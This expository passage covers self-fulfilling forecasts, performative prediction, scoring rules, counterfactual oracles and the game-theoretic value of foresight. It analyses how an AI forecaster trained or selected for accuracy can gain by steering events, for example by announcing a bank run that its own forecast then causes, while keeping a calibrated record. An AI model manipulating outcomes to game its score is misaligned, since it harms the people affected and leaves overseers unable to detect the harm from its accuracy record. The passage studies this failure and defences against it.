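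Merton warned of a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes self-fulfilling forecasts from merely correct ones by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Merton's bank would have survived if its depositors had not believed the rumour, whereas an insolvent bank would have failed anyway.

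That test is hard to apply because both cases look the same to an observer. Economic historians check whether a bank's earlier accounts and outside economic shocks could have predicted its failure. If not, they treat self-fulfilling panic as a plausible cause. Experiments give firmer evidence. In one that Biggs describes, listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed the song was popular with other users. Such experiments probably understate the effect, since people take less notice of a claim when they suspect a trick.

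The reverse case is a warning that people heed. Suppose the neighbouring power would blockade the cabinet's port in 40% of crises like the present one if the government did nothing, and in 10% if the government sent naval reinforcements. The government sends them whenever the forecast is 20% or higher. If the system forecasts 40% in each of 100 such crises, the government reinforces the port every time, and 10 blockades follow instead of 40.

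The warnings prevented 30 blockades, but they also made the system look inaccurate. Events to which it gave 40% happened 10% of the time, and its average Brier score is 0.18. A rival system that forecast 10% each time, and whose forecasts nobody saw, would have scored 0.09. An official who compared the two records would switch to the rival. The government would then receive forecasts of 10%, keep its ships at home and suffer about 40 blockades, and the rival's score would rise to 0.33. To judge a forecaster fairly, a government has to record who saw each forecast before the outcome and what they did about it.

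### When a self-consistent forecast exists

In the port example, no announced number can be right. Any forecast of 20% or more makes the true chance 10%, and any lower forecast makes it 40%. Some social scientists once suspected that all public forecasts had this problem. They reasoned that if a forecaster adjusts the number to allow for the public's reaction, the public will react to the new number too, and the corrections will never end.

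Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that the endless corrections need not matter, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election polls that year. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that both works relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology. For a single probability, the argument can be shown in a simple diagram.

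Let P be the announced probability and R(P) the true probability after people have heard it and reacted. Draw a square with P along the bottom and R(P) up the side, both running from 0 to 1, and add the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A forecast is self-consistent, meaning still correct after the reaction, where the curve R meets the diagonal. At the left edge the curve cannot be below the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0. At the right edge it cannot be above the diagonal, because no probability is more than 1. A curve without breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. In symbols,

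R(0) − 0 ≥ 0 and R(1) − 1 ≤ 0

so if R is continuous, R(P) − P equals zero for at least one P.

The port example escapes this argument because its curve jumps from 40% to 10% at the threshold, straight over the diagonal. Suppose the government instead sends more ships the higher the forecast is, so that

R(P) = 0.40 − 0.6P

A forecast of 25% is now self-consistent, because the government responds to it with a moderate force, which lowers the chance of a blockade from 40% to 25%. Smooth reactions are more likely when many people with different thresholds respond than when a single cabinet decides.

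A forecaster might find the 25% by trial and error. Announcing 40% makes the true chance 16%, announcing 16% makes it 30.4%, announcing 30.4% makes it 21.8%, and the forecasts converge on 25%. But this doesn't always work. If R(P) = 0.90 − 1.25P, the self-consistent forecast is 40%. A forecaster who starts at 50% moves to 27.5%, then 55.6%, then 20.5%, getting further from 40% each time. A self-consistent forecast can therefore exist even when repeated corrections never reach it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, complained that a critic, Roger Buck, had misread their theorem on this point.

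The forecaster must then calculate the number, which requires knowing the whole curve, including how much people will believe the announcement. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty of social forecasting is making a correct private forecast. Palacio-Vera objects that forecasters may never find the self-consistent number because the curve is so hard to know. In his model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a public forecast can be right even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even though it would have been wrong if kept private.

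Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more realistic model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist there either, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### A listener who does the opposite

The most extreme reaction comes from people who want to prove the forecaster wrong. For example, a minister deciding whether to sign a treaty might do the opposite of whatever the forecaster predicts. Scriven (1965) used such people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* to argue that some choices are unpredictable in principle.

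Scriven argued that keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem if the minister knows what information the forecaster has and can do the same calculations. She can work out the prediction herself and then act against it. So from that information, the forecaster can reach only a false prediction or none at all.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosophers Lewis and Richardson found that this argument tacitly assumes the forecaster and the minister can both finish their calculations. They saw no reason to believe this. The forecaster has to calculate what the minister will do while she calculates what it will predict, and the more calculation either can do, the more the other needs. If only the forecaster finishes, the minister never learns the prediction and can't break it. If only she finishes, the forecaster has to guess, but its failure shows only that it had too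 little computing power to predict her. Even if every forecaster has someone it can't predict, it doesn't follow that any one person can defeat every forecaster.

Their reply applies only to secret forecasts. If the forecaster announces its prediction, or sells access to a system that the minister can query, the minister can make the prediction false by acting differently, without calculating anything.

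A correct forecast can become possible again if the minister leaves her choice to chance. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide whenever the forecaster gives a 50% chance that she will sign. Then 50% is self-consistent, even though she still defies every other number. A forecast of 50% is also self-consistent under a rule Scriven described, in which someone expected to choose an option r% of the time can choose it (100 − r)% of the time instead. Scriven had used this rule to deny that statistical forecasts escape his argument. To defeat every possible number, the minister needs a rule that makes her chance of signing jump, such as always signing when told 50% or less and never signing when told more.

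The forecaster can also smooth out a jump by adding chance to its own announcements. In the port example, suppose it picks a central figure and adds a random error of up to five percentage points either way, with every error equally likely. If the central figure is 21.25%, the announced number is at least 20% in 62.5% of crises. The government sends reinforcements in those crises, and the overall frequency of blockades is

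0.625 × 10% + 0.375 × 40% = 21.25%

The announcements are now right on average but not individually. Anyone who knows the government's threshold can tell that an announcement of 18% means a 40% chance of a blockade. The country is also worse off than when the system always announced 40% and the government always reinforced the port. A self-consistent forecast can be less useful than a warning that proves wrong because people acted on it.

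The forecaster would do better to announce two causal forecasts, 40% without reinforcements and 10% with them. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government decides, as long as the announcement affects the neighbouring power only through the reinforcements. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops a theory of conditional forecasts for this kind of problem.

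### Performative prediction and retraining

Companies that use predictive models face the same problem on a larger scale. A lender that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical account of such cases.

Let θ stand for a model's settings. Using the model changes how people behave, so the cases it meets come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on those settings. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a case Z, for example its squared error, then

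performative risk of θ = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice because the model both makes the forecasts and helps to produce the cases. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the cases that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those cases leaves it unchanged. When the model gives a single probability and the loss is squared error, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

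The optimal forecast can be different. Suppose that when a lender gives a group of risky applicants a default probability f and sets interest rates accordingly, their true default probability is

R(f) = 0.60 + 0.2f

This is a version of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. The stable forecast is 75%, which produces a default rate of 75% and an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% produces a default rate of 76.7%, so it is wrong by nearly seven points, but its score is slightly better, at 0.183. The exaggerated forecast pushes the default rate further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error.

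Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models, and under some conditions this leads to the stable model. A lender that starts with a forecast of 60% sees defaults of 72% and adopts that figure, then sees 74.4%, then 74.9%, and settles at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the distribution of cases can shift per unit of change in the settings. Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero over repeated rounds if εβ/γ is below 1.

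For a single probability and squared error, γ and β both equal 2. The condition is then that moving the forecast by one point moves the true probability by less than one point. The lender's applicants, with a sensitivity of 0.2, and the government that sends ships in proportion to the forecast, with 0.6, both meet it. The stronger reaction, with 1.25, does not, which is why trial and error failed there. The contrary minister has no finite sensitivity. In an example of the same kind from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0.

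If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle, as a recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), also warns. The survey adds that even when all three hold, retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice developers stop when the updates become small. The theorem is little help with an AI forecasting system built on a large language model, because the model's loss isn't strongly convex in its settings.

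When reactions are weak and the loss is well behaved, stable and optimal models are close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general they can be far apart, and offer algorithms that aim to minimize performative risk directly. A company may reasonably want that if low loss means good decisions. But if the loss only measures forecasting accuracy, the algorithm will improve its score by changing the world whenever that is easier than predicting the world better.

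### When accuracy rewards steering

Suppose a run on a bank has probability 0.10 if the announced forecast is under 30%, and 0.98 otherwise. Two announcements are self-consistent.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.020 |

A forecaster that optimises its score announces 98% and causes the run. If it did this at 1,000 such banks, about 980 would suffer runs instead of about 100. Its forecasts would be honest and perfectly calibrated, so no one could detect the harm from its record. The logarithmic score also favours causing the run, with an expected penalty of 0.098 for announcing 98% and 0.325 for announcing 10%.

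Forecasters get better scores when outcomes are more predictable, whether those outcomes are good or bad. If announcing a 1% chance of a bank run calmed depositors enough to make the chance 1%, the forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.0099 (0 is perfect), and the forecaster would score best by calming them.

The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty fails when the forecast can change the event. A forecaster who states p when the true probability is q expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The proof treats the second term as fixed, but if the announcement affects q, the forecaster can reduce q(1 − q) by pushing q towards 0 or 1. Most work on scoring takes for granted that this can't happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* quotes a rare explicit statement of the assumption, made by McCarthy in 1956, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence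 the event.

A forecaster may also have to exaggerate to get the best score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose depositors react smoothly to an announced probability p:

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The best honest choices are 10% and 90%, which both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. But announcing a 100% chance of a run raises the true chance to 94.6% and improves the expected score to 0.054. The forecaster therefore scores best by making a run likely and overstating its probability.

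Oesterheld and colleagues prove that switching to another standard scoring rule does not remove the problem. Under every strictly proper score, a forecaster can sometimes do better by announcing a number that is not self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. If a smooth reaction curve is drawn at random, then under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

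They also limit how large the error can be. For yes/no questions and the Brier score, if one point of change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most L points, the best-scoring forecast p is wrong by no more than

L × |p − 0.5|

The lender reaches this limit exactly, since 0.2 × 33.3 is 6.7 points. A forecaster therefore has little reason to lie if it has little influence, but might have a strong reason if many depositors trust it. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random reactions, the average distance between the announced and true sets of probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models, so the result shows that sizeable errors are possible but doesn't show how common they are in practice.

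For yes/no questions, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as the user likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the forecast. A human expert might earn millions for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly where the reward is small. The forecaster could also still choose between several self-consistent forecasts, and the rule would always favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, such as peace, blockade and war, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

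*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of scoring rules that, in a model with audits, removes forecasters' incentive to manipulate events through their forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this model covers only yes/no questions and certain kinds of reaction to a forecast.

### What the worry assumes about training

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) introduced many AI safety researchers to the problem. In the story, a company builds a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about, and people argue over whether a system trained only for accuracy could end up manipulating them through self-fulfilling prophecies. The answer depends on how the developer trains the system.

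The system can learn to steer events only if its training includes events that happened after people saw its forecasts. Training on questions that have already resolved doesn't reward it for influencing outcomes, because a forecast made today can't cause a bank run in 2024.

Even with live forecasts, many training methods don't reward steering. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster ends up at or near a self-consistent forecast if each update improves the forecast while treating the outcome's probability as fixed. Repeated retraining can work this way, and so can gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a neural network in small steps. Prediction markets can too, if no single trader can move the price much.

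In the example with the threshold at 30%, if a system starts with a forecast of 25%, bank runs happen in 10% of cases, so training lowers its forecast to 10%. If it starts at 35%, runs happen in 98% of cases, so training raises its forecast to 98%. The system never compares the two outcomes or gains anything from choosing the worse one, so it has no incentive to steer events. But this doesn't protect depositors if the system happens to start above the threshold.

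Other methods do reward the effect of an announcement. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs, and training strengthens those that score best. If the system announced different forecasts to real depositors, training would strengthen the announcements that made runs predictable. Selection can have the same result without the system learning. Suppose a company sells 20 versions of a forecaster in 20 cities and keeps the five with the best records. Versions that announce high probabilities of bank runs score 0.020 and the others score 0.090, where lower is better. The company therefore keeps versions that cause runs, even though neither it nor any version intended to cause them.

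To steer the events it is scored on, a forecaster must also be able to influence them, and most current systems can't. A forecast on ForecastBench, for example, doesn't change how many goals are scored at a World Cup. For now, the worry applies mainly to forecasts that many people trust on subjects where beliefs affect outcomes, such as banks, share prices and international crises. A superintelligent forecaster would probably have that trust. It would also understand how people react well enough to find an announcement that would improve its score without testing it first.

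### Counterfactual oracles

Another approach is to score the forecaster only on events it could not have influenced. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed this for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, and called his design a counterfactual oracle. A random device occasionally seals the system's answer so that nobody reads it, and only sealed answers count towards its score. The system doesn't know in advance which answers will be sealed, so to score well it must always forecast what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Because an unread answer can't affect the event, the usual proof of honesty applies again.

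Suppose the bank's depositors are as calm when they hear no forecast as when they hear a low one. A run then follows 10% of sealed forecasts, so the system forecasts a 10% chance. If depositors read that forecast, they stay just as calm, so it remains correct and does not cause a run.

The system forecasts a 40% risk at the port, which is the risk if the government receives no forecast. The government reinforces the port, and the true risk falls to 10%. The 40% is wrong as a description of what will happen, but it is the warning the government needs.

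The design slows the system's learning and withholds some forecasts from the government. If the device seals 2% of answers, 500 forecasts yield only about 10 scored outcomes. In 100 crises, the government would miss about two warnings, leading to an average of 0.6 extra blockades. Sealing more answers would speed up learning but leave more crises without a warning.

The answers also become less relevant as people come to rely on them. If investors expect a forecast every Monday, a missing one is itself news and may frighten them. The design can't be used for questions about the effects of its own forecasts, such as how voters will react to a published prediction. Sealing an answer also achieves little if a rival company sells a copy of the system that gives everyone the same answer.

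### Predictions as attempts at control

Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy*, worries more about who makes predictions than about how forecasting systems are trained. She argues that predictions by powerful people and companies are often attempts at control. Harford quotes her remark that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

Taken literally, the remark is about certainty, which a good forecaster doesn't claim. An AI system that gives a 70% chance of a record July temperature can't affect the weather, however accurate its forecasts are, so accuracy alone isn't evidence of control.

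Her argument is stronger when the forecaster also decides how to treat the people in the forecast. Merton gave the example of white American trade unionists who excluded black workers because they expected them to break strikes. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so many did break strikes, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton wrote that this strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted black workers. This is close to the test Biggs proposes, because changing how people acted on the prediction changed the outcome.

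In a related example, white Americans used the belief that black children were less intelligent to justify spending less on black schools. Biggs suspects that this belief mostly rationalised hatred and fear. If they had stopped believing it, they might still have refused to pay for equal schools. In that case the prediction only excused their control, and correcting it would have changed little.

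A forecast can change people's behavior without being an attempt to control it. The lender's forecasts raise the default rate, but the lender loses money when customers default, so it has no obvious reason to want that result. Showing an attempt at control would require evidence that people behave differently when they don't hear the forecast, and that the forecaster or its owner gains from the change. Occasionally withholding forecasts at random, as a counterfactual oracle does, would provide the first kind of evidence. The owner's contracts and investments could provide the second.

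A few striking examples can't establish Véliz's claim that such predictions are "often" attempts at control, which would require a count of cases. But the bank-run example shows why the possibility deserves attention. If the system's owner has bet on the bank's failure, announcing the 98% forecast both makes the owner money and improves the system's accuracy record.

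## When foresight helps against an opponent and when it does not

A storm takes the same course whether or not anyone has forecast it, but a rival state may change its plans if it suspects that its neighbour can predict them. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* treats this as one of the main differences between deciding alone and competing. A forecast that would be valuable to someone deciding alone may therefore be worth nothing against an opponent, and in some conflicts a reputation for foresight is a disadvantage.

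### One decision maker facing nature

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Going without protection has an expected cost of p × L, so anyone who wants the lowest average cost should

protect if p > C / L

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. It explains why the government that could spend 10 million on a stockpile to prevent a loss of 100 million did so whenever the chance of a blockade was above 10%. Roulston applies the rule to the boy who cried wolf. If running to the flock is a tenth as bad for the villagers as a wolf's attack, the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, so almost nine in ten of his alarms could be false without any error on his part.

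A forecast is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected cost. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with this way of pricing information, which it dates to 1966. In the example of 200 maritime disputes, a government that knew only the average risk of 12% paid 10 million per dispute. The forecaster who sorted the disputes, giving 75% for 20 of them and 5% for the other 180, reduced this to 5.5 million, so those forecasts were worth up to 4.5 million per dispute. Perfect foresight would have reduced the cost to 1.2 million and been worth 8.8 million.

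Weather services often express a forecast's value as a share of the value of perfect foresight. Here the share is 4.5 / 8.8, or 51%. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, the share is highest for users whose ratio of cost to loss equals the average frequency of the event. Without a forecast, these users have no reason to prefer either choice, so they benefit most from one. The government would be in this position if the stockpile cost 12 million, and the sorting forecaster's share would then be 60%.

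A forecast's value can be completely unrelated to its accuracy. Another hypothetical forecaster, the clearing forecaster, correctly identifies 100 of the disputes as safe, gives them 0%, and gives 24% to the rest. The table shows the government's total cost, in millions, if it follows each forecaster.

| Cost of one stockpile | Constant (Brier score 0.106) | Sorting (0.062) | Clearing (0.091) |
|---|---|---|---|
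| 4 | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

When a stockpile costs 4 million, the sorting forecaster is far more accurate than the constant one but saves the government no more money. Its forecasts of 5% and 75% are both above the 4% threshold, so the government stockpiles every time, as it would have done anyway. When a stockpile costs 80 million, none of the forecasts is high enough to justify one. The clearing forecaster has a worse Brier score than the sorting one but saves the government more money when a stockpile costs 4 or 10 million, because it identifies disputes where the stockpile would be wasted.

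*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives an exact general condition for information to have positive value, based on the set of beliefs for which each action is best. With only two actions, one is best when the probability is below the threshold and the other when it is above. A forecast then has value only if it can move the government's probability from one side of the threshold to the other.

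### Why free information cannot hurt someone who decides alone

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information, X, is at least as good as another, Y, for every decision maker if and only if someone with X's signals could imitate Y's by garbling them (theorem as stated in Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003, *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*). Garbling means adding noise or throwing detail away.

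A government that receives the sorting forecaster's reports can always ignore them and assume 12%, which is what the constant forecaster reports. So no government does worse with the sorting forecaster than with the constant one, whatever its costs. But nobody can derive the clearing forecaster's reports from the sorting forecaster's, or the reverse, so which of those two is better depends on the price of the stockpile.

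Having no information at all is the extreme case of garbling, so a free forecast can never lower a lone decision maker's expected result. The worst she can do with it is ignore it. In symbols, if s is the signal and a the action,

average over s of [best expected result given s] ≥ best expected result from a single fixed a

The result assumes that she interprets the signal correctly. The overconfident forecaster gave the same information as the sorting forecaster, but its numbers were misleading. When a stockpile cost 4 million, a government that took those numbers literally paid 180 million more than it would have with no forecaster.

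### What an edge is worth in a betting market

A bettor also has to decide how much to stake. If her bets are too small to move the price, she can treat the market much as a farmer treats the weather. Her edge is how much more accurate her forecast is than the price.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs m dollars, and she correctly believes that the probability is p, which is higher than m. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the share of her wealth to stake if she wants it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. For this contract, the rule is

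stake = (p − m) / (1 − m)

At a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 60%, the stake is 20% of her wealth. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so its average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = +0.020

That is about 2% a bet, and after 100 bets she would typically have about 7.5 times as much as she started with. If the true chance is really 50%, the same stake gives

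0.5 × ln 1.2 + 0.5 × ln 0.8 = −0.020

and after 100 bets she would typically have 13% of her money left. Her wealth now shrinks even though each bet is fair, because a 20% loss takes more than a 20% gain to repair. The 20% stake breaks even at a true chance of about 55%, so a bettor who believes her edge is twice its real size gets no growth at all. Betting half as much is a common precaution. With a 10% stake she gains 1.5% a bet if she is right about the 60% and loses only 0.5% if she has no edge.

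Kelly's rule also connects betting profits to forecasting scores. If a bettor gives an event probability p and the market gives it m, following the rule multiplies her wealth by p/m when the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) when it does not. The logarithm of her overall multiplier is therefore the market's total logarithmic penalty minus her own, so she makes money only if her logarithmic score is better than the market's. FutureEval compares bots with professionals using scores of the same form. If the bot team had bet this way at prices equal to the professionals' forecasts, it would have lost about 18% of its wealth per question in the second quarter of 2025 and about 0.26% in summer 2026.

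For small edges, the growth rate is roughly (p − m)² / (2m(1 − m)), so halving the edge cuts growth to a quarter. At a price near 50%, an edge of ten percentage points gives 2% growth per bet, five points give 0.5%, and one point gives 0.02%, which even a tiny trading fee would wipe out.

### Holmes, Moriarty and matching pennies

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used a Sherlock Holmes story to show why perfect foresight is puzzling when people try to outguess each other. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and his enemy Moriarty is following him. The train stops once, at Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty kills Holmes. Holmes should get off at Canterbury if he thinks Moriarty will go to Dover. But Moriarty can work that out and get off at Canterbury too, and then Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without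 end.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by letting both men choose at random. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Holmes does best by getting off at Canterbury with probability 60%. Moriarty's expected result is then

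- at Dover, 0.4 × 100 = 40
- at Canterbury, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40

Suppose Moriarty now gets a superintelligent forecaster. If Holmes reasons his way to a decision, the forecaster may be able to predict it by following his reasoning, and Moriarty could score 100 every time. But if Holmes draws lots on the train after Moriarty has committed to a choice, the forecaster can predict only the odds, and Moriarty's expected score is 40 whatever he does, the same as without the forecaster.

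Matching pennies is a simpler game of this kind. Two players each show one side of a coin. One of them, the forecaster, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If he predicts his opponent's choice correctly with probability a, he earns on average

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

An opponent who truly randomises 50–50 limits any forecaster to an accuracy of a = 0.5 and a profit of zero. If she shows heads 60% of the time, the forecaster can always show heads and earn 0.2 per round. If her choices follow a pattern that lets him predict 80% of them, he earns 0.6 per round.

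He takes a risk by exploiting her habits. If he always shows heads, his profit may last only until she notices the pattern in her losses. She can then show tails every time and take 1 from him per round. He is completely safe only if he also randomises evenly, but then he earns nothing from her.

Real opponents can't always randomise. A navy can pick tomorrow's patrol route at random, but it can't decide overnight whether to have a blockading fleet ready, because ships need months of preparation. A government may also have one plan that is much better than the others, so choosing at random would risk picking a much worse one. Foresight helps most against opponents whose choices are slow, visible or hard to vary, and least when they choose quickly and repeatedly between equally good options.

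### Using a forecast can reveal it

Matching pennies is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in such games, extra information can never lower a player's payoff in equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. But the information may lose its value with use, because the opponent can learn from the informed player's actions.

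Imagine that shifting sandbanks have closed one of two channels for the season, and only a smuggler's forecaster knows which. Every night the smuggler sends an unmanned boat down one channel, and the coastguard patrols one. A boat gets through if it takes the open channel while the patrol is in the other. The coastguard at first thinks each channel is equally likely to be open. It sees which channel each boat takes, but neither side learns which boats arrived until the season ends.

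On a single night, the smuggler uses the open channel and the coastguard has to guess, so the boat gets through half the time, compared with a quarter of the time without the forecast. Over a long season, a smuggler who always used the open channel would reveal it on the first night, and the coastguard would patrol it from then on. He does better to ignore the forecast and toss a coin every night, which gets a quarter of his boats through. A theorem by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, which Lehrer and Rosenberg build on, implies that no strategy gives him a higher long-run average, so the forecast gives him no advantage over an endless season.

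This is an extreme case, and in other games the informed player should use some or all of what he knows. A forecast keeps more of its value if a state needs it only once, for the decision that matters most, than if the state has to act on it every week while an opponent watches.

### The paradox of omniscience

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the predictor's rank first.

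| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Predictor drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose one driver, the predictor, can perfectly predict what the opponent will do, and the opponent knows it. If the opponent plans to swerve, the predictor will drive straight, leaving the opponent with 2. If the opponent plans to drive straight, the predictor will swerve, because 2 is better than a crash. As Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* points out, an all-knowing player can still die. The opponent therefore drives straight and gets 4.

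The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience and discussed it in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) examines the idea as a "surprising proposition" about certain games. The predictor is in the same position as a player who moves second and always gives the best reply, which is a bad position in Chicken. An opponent who didn't know about the predictor's ability would have no special reason to drive straight.

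The argument also requires the opponent to trust the forecaster's accuracy. Suppose the predictor always acts on a forecast that is right with probability r, and suppose the ranks are real payoffs except that a crash costs both drivers 20. The opponent expects

- 4r − 20(1 − r) from driving straight
- 2r + 3(1 − r) from swerving

Driving straight is better for the opponent only if r is above 0.92. The worse a crash would be, the more accurate the opponent must believe the forecaster is before it makes sense to bully the forecaster. Even a very good AI forecasting system probably wouldn't inspire that much confidence in a nuclear crisis.

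The predictor may be able to avoid this disadvantage if players can take turns changing course after their first choices, as they can in Brams's theory of moves. If both have swerved and the opponent switches to driving straight, the predictor can switch too. The opponent then has to swerve again to avoid the worst outcome, and ends up with 2 instead of 3. An opponent who thinks that far ahead keeps swerving. This works only if the players can retreat from the worst outcome, which is true of a mobilisation but not of a collision or a nuclear exchange.

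The predictor could instead give up its freedom to respond, for example by publicly ordering its ships to hold their position regardless of the forecast. An opponent who believes the order does better to swerve. But either side can make such a commitment, and a forecaster doesn't help a side make it first.

In other conflicts, a reputation for foresight deters attacks. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a raid if the defender does not expect it and loses 10 if the defender does. The raid is worth trying only if the defender foresees fewer than half of such raids, so a defender known to foresee more than half will face none. The attacker wants to avoid being predicted because the defender's best reply to a predicted raid is to resist. In Chicken, the best reply to a predicted attack is to give way, so the opponent wants the attack to be foreseen.

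### When knowing more makes both sides worse off

Lehrer and Rosenberg credit *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) with the observation that a player may prefer to give up useful information because doing so leads to a better equilibrium for them. An invented example shows how this can happen.

Exactly one of two valleys contains a mineral deposit. Company A publicly chooses a valley to mine, and company B then chooses one. A company that mines the deposit alone earns 6. If both choose the valley with the deposit, competition for workers and land reduces their profits to 2 each. A company in the empty valley earns nothing.

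| Situation | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company knows where the deposit is | 3 | 3 |
| A knows, but B doesn't realise it | 6 | 0 |
| A knows, and B knows that A knows | 2 | 2 |

If neither company knows which valley has the deposit, B picks the valley that A did not, which gives B a one-half chance of having the deposit to itself. If B knows that A has a reliable forecast, it follows A. A can't gain by choosing the empty valley to mislead B, because it would earn nothing there. So the forecast doubles A's expected profit if B doesn't know about it, but cuts that profit by a third if B does.

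Lehrer and Rosenberg credit Abraham Neyman with the point that a player might prefer not to receive information because others would know about it. In *The Positive Value of Information* (1991), Neyman argues that comparing two separate games, as the table does, is the wrong way to measure the value of information. He places both situations inside one larger game and proves that a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same can't be worse off in equilibrium.

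In the mining example, suppose company A has a forecast with some probability, and company B knows that probability but never learns whether A has the forecast. If the probability is below one half, B goes to the other valley, and A earns 6 with the forecast and 3 without it. If the probability is above one half, B follows A, and A earns 2 with the forecast and 1 without it. A does better with the forecast in both cases, but B's belief that A probably has it reduces A's profit. A does worst when it has a reputation for foresight but no forecast.

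Kamien and his colleagues mainly study a "maven", an outsider who knows something that matters to the players but does not take part in the game. They define the set of outcomes that the maven can bring about by choosing whom to inform. A geologist who knows where the deposit is could produce any row of the table. She could charge A up to 3 for a private tip, then charge B up to 2 for telling B that A has had one. An AI company that sells forecasts to rival states would have the same kind of power, even if all its forecasts were accurate.

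*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that the marginal value of information can be negative in almost every game unless there are limits on how the details of the game may change. This shows that more information could hurt a player in almost any game, but not how often it does in practice. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which every player gains from more information. In these games, one outcome is at least as good for everyone as any other that they could reach. An example would be two allied navies trying to meet at the safer of two ports. Being better informed never hurts a player in a zero-sum game either, so the danger is greatest when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Most international crises are like that, because both sides want to prevail and neither wants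 a ruinous war.

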